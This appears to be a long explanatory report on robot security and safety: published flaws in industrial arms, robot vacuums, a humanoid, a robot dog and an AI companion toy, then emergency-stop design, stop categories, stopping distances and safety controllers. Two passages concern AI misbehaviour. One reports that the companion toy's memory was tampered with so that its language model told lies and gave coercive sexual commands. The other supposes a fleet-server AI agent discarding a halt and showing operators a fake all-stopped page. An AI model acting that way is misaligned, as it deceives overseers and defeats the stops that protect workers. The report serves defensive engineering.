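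Nobody can be sure which signature schemes will last, so makers need a way to replace them. SUIT manifests must support several signers and algorithms, so a maker could sign each update under two unrelated schemes and program the robot to require both signatures. This takes extra memory and processing time, which small microcontrollers may not have. Changing a key or algorithm in read-only memory requires replacing the chip.

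The update that introduces a new signature scheme must be signed under the old one, because the robot can't yet check any other kind of signature. The maker must send it before anyone breaks the old scheme, because afterwards the robot can't distinguish the genuine update from a forgery. Uptane warns that vehicles can miss key changes while offline for long periods. A robot that comes out of storage after the old scheme is broken would have the same problem, and a technician would have to install the new key in person.

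## Security flaws found in robots and their cloud services

Researchers have taken control of robots through controllers or servers that accepted commands from unauthorized people. They did not need to forge a signature or steal a signing key. The published cases range from a factory arm in 2017 to vacuums, toys, a humanoid and a robot dog in 2026. They differ in how much an intruder could control and in whether the maker could repair the flaw on its own server or had to change every robot.

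### A factory arm in 2017

Quarta and colleagues tested a caged ABB arm with an IRC5 controller. They found that an attacker with network access to the controller could take over its main computer without a valid password. Because the controller didn't check signatures on its firmware, the attacker could then take over the other computers that loaded their software from the main one, including the teach pendant.

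To see what such an intruder could do, the researchers altered the settings for one joint and programmed the arm to move in a straight line. The tool strayed from the line by less than 2 millimetres, which can be enough to ruin a part. They also made the pendant display manual mode and motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with its motors on, so a worker who trusted the display could have walked up to an arm that was free to move.

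The researchers prepared a more destructive attack, which would have forced the joints past their physical limits, but did not run it because they couldn't risk breaking the arm. Instead they showed the altered settings to a technician who normally operated the arm, and he or she confirmed that they would damage it. The evidence for this attack is therefore the technician's opinion and a reading of the controller's software.

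The relay-based safety board and its wired emergency stop did not depend on the computers that the researchers had taken over. This was case 1, hostile control software with a working safety controller, so a worker who saw the arm misbehave could still have stopped it. But a false display can keep the worker from recognising the danger. Quarta and colleagues warned that a confused operator might react too slowly to a sudden movement.

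The researchers were more worried about YuMi, an ABB robot that works beside people without a cage. On YuMi, software switched between manual and automatic mode, while the arm they tested had a key switch wired to the safety board. They had no YuMi to test, but its code suggested that an intruder with access to the pendant could change the mode without the operator.

ABB confirmed the flaws and patched or mitigated them, although some were hard to remove without disrupting the controller's startup. It published an advisory before the study appeared, to give customers time to install the new releases.

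Nobody counted how many robot arms were vulnerable, but the researchers used search services that index internet-connected devices to find 28 industrial robots, from several makers, that were reachable from the internet. They did not connect to any of them, for ethical reasons. They also sent a survey to 50 robotics experts. Of the 20 who replied, about 30% had robots accessible from the internet, and more than half did not consider a cyberattack a realistic threat. The sample is too small to describe the industry, and most respondents were academics.

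### Vacuums and toys that depend on a maker's server

The cases of 2026 mostly involve robots that stay connected to their maker's cloud. Early that year, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. Fortune (2026) reported that DJI's servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) also lists remote control of the vacuums among the effects.

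DJI's server correctly authenticated Azdoufal's vacuum, meaning it established who was sending the request. The flaw was in authorization, which determines what a sender may do. According to DroneXL (2026), the server let any authenticated device read the messages of every other device on the system. DJI's portable batteries used the same system, so they were visible too.

DroneXL reports that DJI repaired the flaw with two automatic patches, on 8 and 10 February. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that an internal review found the problem in late January, that two outside researchers then reported it, and that owners got the repair automatically. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and attributed the activity it saw mainly to researchers' tests.

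TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that DJI was still patching other flaws after the first repair. One of them let someone watch a Romo's video without its PIN, and DJI told The Verge that it fixed this in late February. A PIN that someone can bypass does not independently protect the camera. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* advertises a "coming soon" option that would offer more protection. The vacuum would process video and maps itself without uploading them, so a permission error on the server would expose less data.

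Vacuums from SharkNinja, which sells the Shark brand, had a very similar flaw. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a researcher known as tokay0 found that the digital certificate identifying one vacuum to the cloud also had permission to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and could control one from the other. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also reach the live camera, the stored map and the household's Wi-Fi password.

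He also monitored a single region for a day and logged more than 1.5 million serial numbers from Shark devices. About 674,000 of these responded in a way that suggested they had the command feature, which gives a rough idea of how many vacuums might have been vulnerable. He did not take control of them. SharkNinja fixed the permissions in its cloud on 20 July 2026, according to the researcher, and owners did not have to install anything.

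The third household case involved Eiliko, a small companion robot from Energize Lab whose replies come from an AI language model and can themselves do harm. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge in which Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet of 68,000 robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

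Azdoufal also changed the memory of one Eiliko that a reporter had bought for the test. The robot then called the reporter by the wrong name, said that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and maintained that the Earth is flat. Some of its safeguards still worked, and it advised against getting into a stranger's car. But in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once, but he demonstrated them on only one robot. The company would not answer questions about the exposed data.

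Cutting power to Eiliko's motors would not have stopped it from speaking. The listener relied on the model's refusals for protection, and these depended on software that someone could influence remotely. For a child, the safeguards independent of that software were probably an adult in the room and a way to switch the toy off.

### Flaws in the robots themselves

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Each flaw gave an intruder full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, one from a nearby network and the other from Bluetooth range. A repair in the cloud was only part of the solution.

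The Bluetooth route also relied on a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which released a robot's secret key to any customer with a valid account without checking that the customer owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July, before Laflamme published. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that this blocked the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. Someone who already had the key, or an account linked to that robot, could still exploit the flaws on the robot.

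Fixing those flaws requires new firmware. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm which release contained a fix. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. had reported that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and that this version reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not checked this himself.

He also said the attack could spread from one G1 to the next within range without going back to Unitree's server. His test involved two robots in one room, so it doesn't show how far or how fast the attack would spread elsewhere. A year earlier, IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) covered another flaw that let intruders take over Unitree's machines.

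Universal Robots fixed a security flaw in version 5.25.1 of PolyScope, the operating software for its arms. The fix must be installed on the robot itself, so it protects an arm only after the customer updates it. A factory that updates rarely could leave the flaw open for months. An intruder who took over only the operating software would not control the arm's safety processors, which are separate.

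The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces and security teams. Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) published three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app, and no fix has been reported. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, someone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could use its administration page without logging in. That person could watch the cameras, control the sensors and steer the robot.

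An intruder could also send the robot pause, stop and emergency stop commands. The app's emergency stop doesn't protect against this intruder because it uses the same unprotected interface. Another flaw, which NIST (2026) added to the US government's vulnerability database on 27 July, lets someone on the local network cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control. The operator would then need a way to stop the robot without the app.

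In early December, Modern Robotics & A.I. found that INCIBE's advisory still listed no solution. Until there is one, owners can limit the danger by controlling who joins the robot's Wi-Fi network.

| Robot | Scale | What a researcher or intruder could reach | Repair | Safeguard independent of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB arm with IRC5 | One arm tested | Movement, settings and display | New software on each controller | Relay safety board and wired emergency stop |
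| DJI Romo | Nearly 7,000 | Movement, video, sound and floor plans | Automatic, with no action by owners | None known for camera or microphone |
| Shark vacuums | Two tested, about 674,000 possibly open | Movement and, on some models, video, maps and Wi-Fi passwords | On the server | None known for camera |
| Eiliko | About 68,000 for data, one for altered speech | Conversations, profiles and the robot's replies | None confirmed | None known for speech |
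| Unitree G1 EDU | Two tested | Movement, cameras and speakers | Ownership check on the server, then reported new firmware | None known |
| Vision 60 | No public count | Movement, cameras, sensors and the emergency stop command | None reported | None known |

### Why one server error reaches so many robots

Servers run by DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree recognised genuine customers or devices but failed to check which robots each was entitled to reach. Because one set of permissions covered every robot, an error in it exposed thousands of unrelated homes.

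The same arrangement makes the repair quick. Suppose 7,000 robots have a flaw and each owner has to install new firmware. If 80% do so within a month, 1,400 robots are still vulnerable. Correcting a permission on the server protects all 7,000, including those whose owners never heard of the problem. But a server fix can't recover anything an intruder has already copied. A household whose Wi-Fi password had leaked would still need to change it, and a G1 key obtained before July remained useful afterwards.

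Flaws like those in the Vision 60, by contrast, require an intruder to be near each robot. This limits how many robots one person can reach, but no change on a central server will protect those already in use. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will concentrate on credentials, cloud services and update channels. The 2026 cases support this prediction for credentials and cloud services. None of the researchers is known to have obtained a maker's signing key, so their findings are not examples of case 2, a hostile update channel.

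Signed updates would not have prevented the errors at DJI or SharkNinja. The vacuums could run their makers' genuine software and still carry out a stranger's commands, because the commands arrived through the normal server. Someone who can only send commands can do less than hostile control software could in case 1, since the robot's own programs may still reject a command or limit the robot's speed. An intruder with full control of the G1's movement computer can remove that protection by changing those programs.

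### Access and harm

None of these cases is known to have injured anyone. Azdoufal gained access to the Romo fleet and Laflamme took control of two humanoids, but whether such access could lead to an injury depends on how heavy and fast the robot is, who is standing near it, and whether an independent safety mechanism would stop it. Quarta and colleagues kept their robot arm in a cage during their tests. A robot vacuum weighs a few kilograms and moves slowly, so an intruder's access to its camera is probably a greater danger to the household than control of its movement.

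Access is harder to separate from harm when privacy is at stake. Azdoufal searched the Eiliko data for the word "suicide" and found passages in which users asked about death. Those users had lost control of private information even if nobody else ever read it.

The lack of known misuse is only partly reassuring. DJI examined its own systems, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the SharkNinja flaw. But makers could miss some misuse, because when a server wrongly treats a stranger as the owner, the stranger's requests may look much like the owner's in its records. Thousands of robots responding to one account should still stand out.

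### What a count of flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security company VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the group's first figures, based on data up to 16 November.

Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require some other access, such as an account on the machine.

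The database has 255 records specific to robots. An attacker on the network could exploit the flaws in 167 of these (65.5%) without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% of the records for AI software. It judged that 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety.

These figures cover only disclosed flaws. A robot that nobody has examined adds no records, however insecure it is, while a maker that pays researchers to find flaws may accumulate many. Comparing makers by these figures could therefore make the more open one look less secure.

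The number of vulnerability records doesn't show how many robots are affected. The Vision 60's flaws have three official identifiers and the G1 EDU's have two, regardless of how many of either robot are in use. A single permission error in a vacuum maker's cloud could affect more machines than dozens of recorded flaws in research robots. Such an error may not enter a vulnerability database if the maker fixes its server and has no update to announce.

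The true share of flaws fixed could be higher than 49.8%, because makers may have repaired some without publishing any evidence. However, a published fix doesn't protect a robot until its owner installs it. The difference from AI software is still large enough to suggest that robot makers repair flaws less often or document their repairs less well.

A flaw that anyone on the internet can reach and one behind a factory's firewall may also both count as "over a network". The safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen. Estimating injuries from it would require knowing, for each robot, whether a safety controller, a fence or a worker with a stop button would prevent harm, and how often anyone attempts the attack.

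### A security score for three humanoids

In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) searched for research on the security of humanoid and service robots and found 530 papers, of which they read 150 in full and kept 89. From these they collected 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences, and sorted them into seven layers, from the robot's motors and structure through its sensors and decision-making to its interaction with people.

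They then built a table with a row for each attack and a column for each defence, making 1,365 combinations, and gave greater weight to the attacks they considered riskier. In a simplified example, if a robot faces two attacks weighted 3 and 1, a complete defence against only the first scores 75%, while a complete defence against only the second scores 25%. They used Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to validate the scoring.

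The method produced scores from 39.9% to 79.5% for three humanoids: Pepper, a social robot from the Japanese company SoftBank; Unitree's G1 EDU; and Digit, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics. The score reflects how well a robot's defences cover the attacks in the research literature, with weights chosen by the method's designers. A score of 79.5% does not mean that the robot would resist 79.5% of attacks, or that it is twice as safe to stand beside as one with 39.9%.

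That makes the score useful for finding neglected areas. Surve and colleagues found that research offers concrete countermeasures for several attacks on sensors, but few tested defences against attacks that work through a robot's interaction with people. They also argued for hard limits in motor control that would apply even if the layers above it failed.

The seven layers do not include a separate one for the maker's cloud service, where Unitree had no ownership check. A score also cannot account for undiscovered flaws. Laflamme published the two flaws he found in the G1 EDU the year after the assessment.

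## Emergency stops and the removal of motor power

In those published cases, the only known safeguard against dangerous movement that an intruder couldn't reach was the ABB arm's emergency stop, which was wired to a relay board. Other industrial robots have a red button that looks the same, but the parts behind it differ. On some robots, pressing it opens a circuit and cuts power to the motors without any program running, while on others it sends a message that a program has to read and act on.

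### From the button to the motor

Current flows through an emergency stop button until someone presses it. Pressing it opens the contacts, and the loss of current signals the robot to stop. A broken cable has the same effect. If a wire in the emergency stop circuit of a Universal Robots arm breaks, the motors lose power at once, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*. A button that sent a current only when pressed would stop working if the cable broke, and nobody would know until someone pressed the button in an emergency.

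An emergency stop button normally has two contacts, each in its own circuit. Pressing the button opens both, so the robot still stops if one contact sticks. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the emergency stop circuit must keep working after any single fault.

Both circuits lead to a safety relay or a programmable safety controller, which stops the robot when either opens. This device also compares the two circuits. If only one has opened, a part has probably failed, and the robot stays off until someone repairs the fault.

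One of the two common ways to cut motor power is to use contactors, usually two in series so that the power still goes off if the contacts of one have welded together. MiR lists two in the MiR250.

The other way is a safe torque off (STO) circuit inside the drive. A drive turns the motor by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second in a precise pattern. STO blocks the signals that operate the transistors. Voltage may still reach the drive, but without the pattern the motor can't produce torque. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that this makes external contactors unnecessary and shortens response time. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions*, an external safety relay or safety controller has to switch the drive's STO input. If that input blocks the transistors through fixed wiring, neither the control software nor the drive's firmware can restore torque.

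Schneider Electric describes STO as a way to prevent an unintended start. STO does not brake a motor that is already turning, so the motor coasts to a stop unless an outside force such as gravity acts on it. A raised arm without brakes would drop, so the safety circuit also has to cut the current that holds the spring-loaded brakes open. If only the control software operated the brakes, hostile software could keep them open after STO had removed the torque.

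On the Origin One, a wheeled robot from the Dutch company Avular, only the two front motors have brakes, according to Avular's *Emergency stop controller*. Pressing either of the robot's two red buttons cuts power to all the motors, and the braking is sharp enough that Avular warns a tall load could tip the robot over.

On a Universal Robots arm, the teach pendant instead reads the state of its own red button and reports it to the safety controller over a safety-rated digital link, as Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* explains. The safety controller then stops the joints and removes the power. This process does not depend on the control software, so it should still work in case 1. But the company's ordinary updates also reach the safety processors, so in case 2 a hostile release could disable the red button.

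Switching off the mains supply would still stop that arm if someone can reach the switch, but it would not stop a mobile robot, which carries its own battery.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the motors lose power immediately. In category 1, the motors brake the machine to a controlled stop and then lose power. In category 2, the machine makes a controlled stop and the motors keep power.

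A related standard, IEC 61800-5-2, covers safety functions built into drives. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches stop category 0 to safe torque off (STO), category 1 to safe stop 1 (SS1) and category 2 to safe stop 2 (SS2). The standard also requires a defined reaction, such as stopping the motor, when one of these functions detects a fault or a speed above its limit.

Manufacturers use different stop categories for emergency stops. The MiR250's emergency stop is category 0, and its spring-applied brakes close at the same moment, according to MiR's *Safety functions overview*. ABB also makes category 0 the default on its IRB 2600 arm, though it prefers category 1. Universal Robots uses category 1 for emergency stops and category 2 for protective stops, such as those a light curtain triggers.

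| Category | Motor power | Drive function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | STO | Emergency stop on the MiR250 |
| 1 | Off after controlled braking | SS1 | Emergency stop on a Universal Robots arm |
| 2 | Stays on | SS2 | Protective stop on a Universal Robots arm |

An emergency stop may use only category 0 or 1. A protective stop may also use category 2, which leaves the motors powered, if a safety function monitors the standstill. Hostile control software could then try to move the stationary arm. The monitor would detect the movement and cut the power, but the arm might already have moved slightly, which could be enough to injure someone whose hand is between the gripper and a table.

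According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, ISO 13850 requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The designer must also decide which machines each button stops, known as its span of control. In a large plant, one button may stop only one section of the line. DGUV says such buttons need signs and staff need training. Otherwise, somebody could press the nearest button and stop the wrong robots.

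Manufacturers have good reason to prefer category 1. DGUV points out that stopping on the mechanical brakes alone wears them out, which eventually makes the robot less safe. With category 1, the motors do most of the braking, and the brakes only have to hold the arm afterwards. The disadvantage is that the motors must stay powered and controlled until the arm is at rest.

### A worked stopping distance

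DGUV divides the stopping time into a reaction time, before the robot starts to slow down, and a braking time. Suppose a tool is moving at 2 m/s when someone presses the button. The circuits and the controller take 0.1 s to react, and the arm then slows evenly to a standstill in 0.4 s.

A tool moving at 2 m/s travels 0.2 m during a reaction time of 0.1 s. It then brakes for 0.4 s at an average speed of 1 m/s and travels another 0.4 m, so the total stopping distance is 0.6 m.

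For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and an even deceleration *a*, the general formula is

distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

An arm that brakes steadily from 2 m/s to a stop in 0.4 s decelerates at 2/0.4 = 5 m/s². At 1 m/s, the same arm would travel 0.1 m before braking begins and another 0.1 m while braking, for a total of 0.2 m. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a third, from 0.6 m to 0.2 m, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

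Actual stopping distances also depend on the load and on how far the arm is stretched out. Manufacturers publish measured values for the three joints that move the arm furthest, but DGUV treats these as guide values that the installer must check on the finished system. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* gives measurements for particular software settings, including one for acceleration, and notes that the results depend on them. An installer who uses the published distance to place a light curtain is relying on those settings staying the same.

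Universal Robots lets customers set a maximum stopping time and distance as safety functions. The arm then slows down whenever it is moving too fast to stop within these limits. In case 1, this would keep hostile control software from driving the arm too fast to stop in time.

### When hostile software controls the braking

Once a category 0 stop has cut the power, the control software can no longer drive the motors, but during a category 1 stop it may still be running them while a worker waits for the arm to slow down.

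SEW-Eurodrive's *Emergency stop motion parameters* describes a group of settings in the robot's motion software that control how quickly the robot brakes in an emergency. The customer has to choose values that keep the robot within its permitted braking distance. Hostile software could set a much gentler braking rate, keep the arm at full speed, or accelerate it.

In 2015, DGUV considered a similar failure that happens by accident. The electronics that brake a motor are not normally built to safety standards. If they failed during an emergency stop, the motor could run down uncontrolled or even speed up. DGUV judged this unlikely because the same electronics run the robot all day, so a fault would probably show up in production first. It therefore accepted a safe timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay.

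This reasoning doesn't apply to hostile software, which could run production perfectly for months and misbehave only when someone presses the button. The timer is still valuable because it ends the misbehaviour whatever the cause. Danfoss' *STO AND SS1 SAFETY FUNCTIONS* describes a version in which a separate time-delay relay starts the braking, waits for a set time and then triggers STO. The relay takes no measurements that hostile software could falsify.

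A braking monitor can act sooner. SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-r* describes a safety function that monitors the motor's speed during braking and triggers STO if the motor doesn't slow as it should, or once it is at rest. The monitor needs a speed signal that doesn't pass through the control software, because that software could report a normal stop while the arm was still moving at full speed.

The earlier example shows how much these devices matter if we assume that the mechanical brakes alone can stop the tool from 2 m/s in 0.3 s at a constant deceleration. The timer allows 0.5 s for braking, slightly more than a normal stop needs, and the monitor takes 0.1 s to detect that the tool isn't slowing.

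| Stop | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0, brakes only | 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.5 m |
| Category 1, normal braking | 0.2 + 0.4 | 0.6 m |
| Category 1, software holds 2 m/s until the monitor cuts the power | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.7 m |
| Category 1, software holds 2 m/s until the timer cuts the power | 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.3 | 1.5 m |
| Category 1, software accelerates to 3 m/s until the timer cuts the power | 0.2 + 1.25 + 0.675 | About 2.1 m |
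| Category 1, software holds 2 m/s with no timer or monitor | No end to the braking phase | No limit |

With a timer alone, hostile software can more than double the stopping distance. A fence or light curtain placed for a 0.6 m stop would then be too close. Installers could leave enough space for the worst case, but this would take up a lot of factory floor. With a monitor that has its own speed sensor and is backed by a timer, they can leave much less.

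On ABB's IRC5 controller, the customer can set a stop input to category 0 or category 1 in the system parameters, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. If hostile software could change that parameter, it might gain control of a braking phase the installer meant to leave out.

### The enabling switch

A technician programming an arm from inside the fence relies on a three-position enabling switch, which lets the arm move only while the switch is held in its middle position. DGUV explains that once the technician has squeezed the switch fully, letting it return through the middle position must not enable movement again. Some older robots still have two-position switches, which keep the arm enabled if a frightened technician grips harder.

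The enabling switch only permits movement. The technician starts the movement with a separate control, whose signal doesn't have to meet safety standards. DGUV therefore warns that, after a control error, an arm could start moving as soon as someone presses the enabling switch. Malicious control software could cause the same thing.

The technician can still let go, but how far the arm travels before stopping depends on its speed. If they take 0.3 s to react and the arm stops as in the earlier example, the tool moves about 11 cm in total at the usual manual limit of 250 mm/s, and 1.2 m at 2 m/s. The 250 mm/s limit must therefore work independently of the control software. However, the standard in force when DGUV wrote its guide allowed robots without safe monitoring of this speed if the risk assessment supported it. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the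 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations, lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function.

An enabling switch also works only in manual mode. Universal Robots recommends a separate mode switch wired to the safety inputs. Without one, the arm's user interface determines the mode, and the enabling switch has no effect when the interface is in run mode. In case 1, hostile software might therefore be able to change the mode while a technician inside the fence was relying on the enabling switch. Quarta and colleagues raised the same concern about YuMi.

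Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains that ISO 10218-1:2025 makes the three-position switch mandatory, even on arms designed to work beside people, where it used to be optional. The standard also requires safety-rated switching between automatic and manual mode. The company plans to have its products certified to the new edition by January 2027, but arms already in factories can keep operating under their original certification.

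### Preventing an unexpected restart

A robot that has stopped becomes dangerous again when its motors regain power. The red emergency stop button latches when pressed, and the stop lasts until someone releases the button by hand. Releasing it must not restart the robot. On the MiR250, someone has to release every emergency stop button and then press Restart on the robot itself. On ABB's arm, someone has to press the Motors On button after the reset.

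An intruder on the fleet server can't press an emergency stop, because it is a physical button. Control software can't imitate a press either if the safety controller reads the button directly, but hostile software could if the button only sends a request to the main computer.

ManualsLib's *The Safe torque off function*, from the manual for an industrial drive, lists prevention of unexpected start-up among the standard requirements that safe torque off (STO) meets. While the STO circuit is open, the motor won't turn even if the control software sends start commands.

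ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has a separate clause on the interlock that prevents an unwanted start or restart. Universal Robots notes that the previous edition didn't explicitly require this interlock. The new edition also requires a single point of control, so that programs on other computers can't start the arm while someone is controlling it from the teach pendant. This would stop a remote intruder from moving the arm during maintenance, but not hostile software already running in the arm's own controller.

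In a programmable safety controller, the ban on automatic restart can depend on a setting. The emergency stop function for PLCnext, a family of industrial controllers, has one input that determines whether the function resets automatically after someone releases the button, and another that determines what happens when the controller starts up. The customer sets both based on their own risk analysis. In case 3, someone could change these settings so that a robot regained power as soon as a worker released the button.

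IDEC's *Intended resetting* explains that ISO 13850 also requires someone to inspect the machine and find out why the button was pressed before anyone releases it. An inspection can find a jammed box or a broken gate switch, but hostile software leaves no visible trace on the machine. After an unexplained movement, it would be safer to leave the button pressed until someone has checked the software.

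### Stops by radio and over the network

A wired button has to be on the robot or next to it. This suits an arm in a fixed cell, but a worker who sees a mobile robot driving towards a colleague may be across the aisle, too far away to reach the button.

A safety-rated radio stop lets an operator cut a robot's power from a distance. The transmitter continually sends messages that permit the robot to run, and a receiver on the robot cuts the power if they stop arriving, whether because the operator has pressed the button, the battery is flat or the transmitter is out of range. An intruder who jams the radio can therefore stop the robot, which may be expensive but is usually safe. To keep the robot running against the operator's wishes, the intruder would have to forge valid messages.

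FORT Robotics' *Wireless E-Stopping Improves Safety Around Warehouse Robots* describes such a system in a caged warehouse area. Each robot carries a receiver, and another unit is mounted on the door. Opening the door stops every robot inside. The company's *Vehicle Safety Controller Hardware Manual* (2021) describes relay outputs on the receiver that can stop the motion equipment directly, so the stop needn't go through the robot's main computer. The receiver also has a USB port for programming and configuration, so someone who can plug in a laptop could perhaps alter the stop, as in case 3.

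The delay before a receiver cuts the power adds to the stopping distance. If the receiver waits 0.2 s for a missing message, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.4 m. A shorter wait would reduce this distance but cause more false stops in a building with poor reception.

In an ordinary network stop, an operator clicks a button on a web page, the fleet server sends a message over Wi-Fi, and the robot's main computer tells its motion controller to stop. If the message is lost, the robot keeps moving unless its software is designed to stop it when messages no longer arrive. The message also has no guaranteed delivery time.

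A fleet-wide halt sends this message to every robot at once. It is useful when the robots' own software is sound, for instance after a mapping error has sent dozens of them down a blocked aisle. It may also help if an AI agent on the fleet server is issuing dangerous orders, but only if the halt reaches the robots by a route that bypasses the server. Otherwise, the agent could discard the halt and show the operator a page on which every robot appears to have stopped.

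In cases 1 and 2, the halt fails because it depends on the software it is meant to override. The fleet server's "cancel" command fails for the same reason, and the emergency stop in the Vision 60's app has a similar weakness.

FORT's door switch shows that a fleet-wide stop doesn't have to work this way. A company could fit every robot with a radio receiver wired to its motor power and keep a few transmitters around the building. The main difficulty would be false alarms. If someone had to reset 100 robots in person after each stop, at one minute per robot, a single false alarm would take 100 minutes of work to clear. After several, managers would be tempted to switch the system off.

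### The stops in the three cases

The table applies only if the robot is safe once it has stopped, which isn't always true of a robot that needs power to stay upright.

| Kind of stop | Case 1: hostile control software | Case 2: hostile update channel | Case 3: altered safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button wired through relays, category 0 | Works | Works, because the relays have no software | Works unless someone rewires it |
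| Button read by a programmable safety controller, category 0 | Works | Fails if updates can change the controller | May fail |
| Category 1 with a separate timer relay | Works, possibly over a longer distance | The same, if the button and timer don't need updatable software | Works if both bypass the altered controller |
| Category 1 with no independent timer or monitor | May fail | May fail | Works only if the button's signal still gets through |
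| Enabling switch read by a safety controller | Works if hostile software can't change the mode | Fails if updates can change the controller | May fail |
| Safety-rated radio stop with its own relays | Works | Works if updates can't change the radio units | Works if the relays cut motor power directly |
| Ordinary network halt | Fails | Fails | Works while the control software is sound |

The network halt works better in case 3 than in the other two. If someone has disabled only the safety controller, the control software is still intact and will carry out a halt command. A robot with both kinds of stop would therefore have some protection in each case, as long as no single update could change both.

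A button wired straight to relays is the most reliable emergency stop, but all it can do is cut motor power. It can't check whether an arm is slowing down properly or tell a person from a pallet. Manufacturers moved to programmable safety controllers partly to gain such functions. A robot could have both, with a safety controller for everyday protection and a relay circuit for the red button. The relay circuit would cost extra and need its own regular test.

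### Noticing the danger and reaching the button

An emergency stop requires a person to act, so Universal Robots tells customers not to use it as routine protection. IBF Solutions gives a lower default reliability requirement for the emergency stop than for the automatic protective stop.

The worker first has to notice that something is wrong. An arm that suddenly swings at full speed is obvious. Hostile software could instead move the arm along its usual path and deviate only when somebody came close, so the worker would have no warning until the last moment.

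A worker can easily take longer to react than the robot does. If the worker needs one second to understand what is happening and press the button, a tool moving at 2 m/s covers 2 m before the robot receives any signal. Adding the 0.6 m stopping distance brings the total to 2.6 m, which is farther than many robot arms can reach. The tool would hit someone nearby before the stop took effect, so the button is more likely to prevent a second injury than the first.

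The button also has to be within reach and connected. DGUV calls for one at every place where people operate the robot, but someone pinned by the arm may not be able to reach it. Some factories unplug teach pendants and move them between robots, and the red button on an unplugged pendant does nothing. DGUV asks factories to store unplugged pendants where nobody could mistake them for working ones in an emergency.

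Stopping the arm may not end the danger, because the brakes lock it in place even if it is pressing against someone's chest. ABB's emergency stop therefore leaves the manual brake-release circuits powered, so that a colleague can free the joints and push the arm away. A heavy arm may sink under its own weight when its brakes are released, so rescuers need to know which joint to release and how to support the arm beforehand. The tool can also be dangerous. An emergency stop on a Universal Robots arm cuts power to the tool connection, and the arm's safety system doesn't monitor the gripper, so a gripper that needs power to hold its load could drop it on someone underneath.

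## Safety controllers and what their ratings assume

A programmable safety controller can do more than a relay circuit, but it is a computer, so it can break down or contain programming errors. Its makers design it to detect its own faults and stop the machine. They publish a rating of how rarely it should fail to do so, and the rating assumes that every failure is accidental.

### Two channels that check each other

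A typical safety controller contains two processors. Each reads one of the two contacts in a gate switch or emergency stop button, runs its own copy of the safety program and controls its own output. The motors get power only while both outputs are on, so if one processor freezes, the other can still stop the robot.

When a worker opens the gate of a robot cell, the two contacts in the gate switch rarely open at the same instant, so the controller allows a short difference, perhaps a few hundredths of a second. Each of the controller's two processors checks whether the arm must stop and sends its result to the other. If both find that it must, they switch off their outputs. If only one has detected the open gate, the controller still stops the arm, because it can't determine which processor is right.

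This comparison misses faults that haven't affected a result yet. An output transistor stuck on, for example, looks normal while the robot is running. The controller therefore switches each output off for less than a millisecond, too briefly for a contactor to react, and checks that the voltage falls. It sends similar pulses through the input wiring to detect short circuits between wires. It also tests its memory and processors in the background, and a watchdog timer switches the outputs off if a processor doesn't signal it on time.

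When a test finds a dangerous fault, the controller switches off the outputs and keeps them off until someone has dealt with the fault. For an arm behind a fence, most faults then only interrupt production. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the tests detect. The test circuits can also fail. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the Finnish consultancy Gofore, describes frequent disputes with assessors over "diagnostics of diagnostics", meaning whether a controller must also test its test circuits. Gofore hopes that clearer rules in the third edition of IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, will end these disputes.

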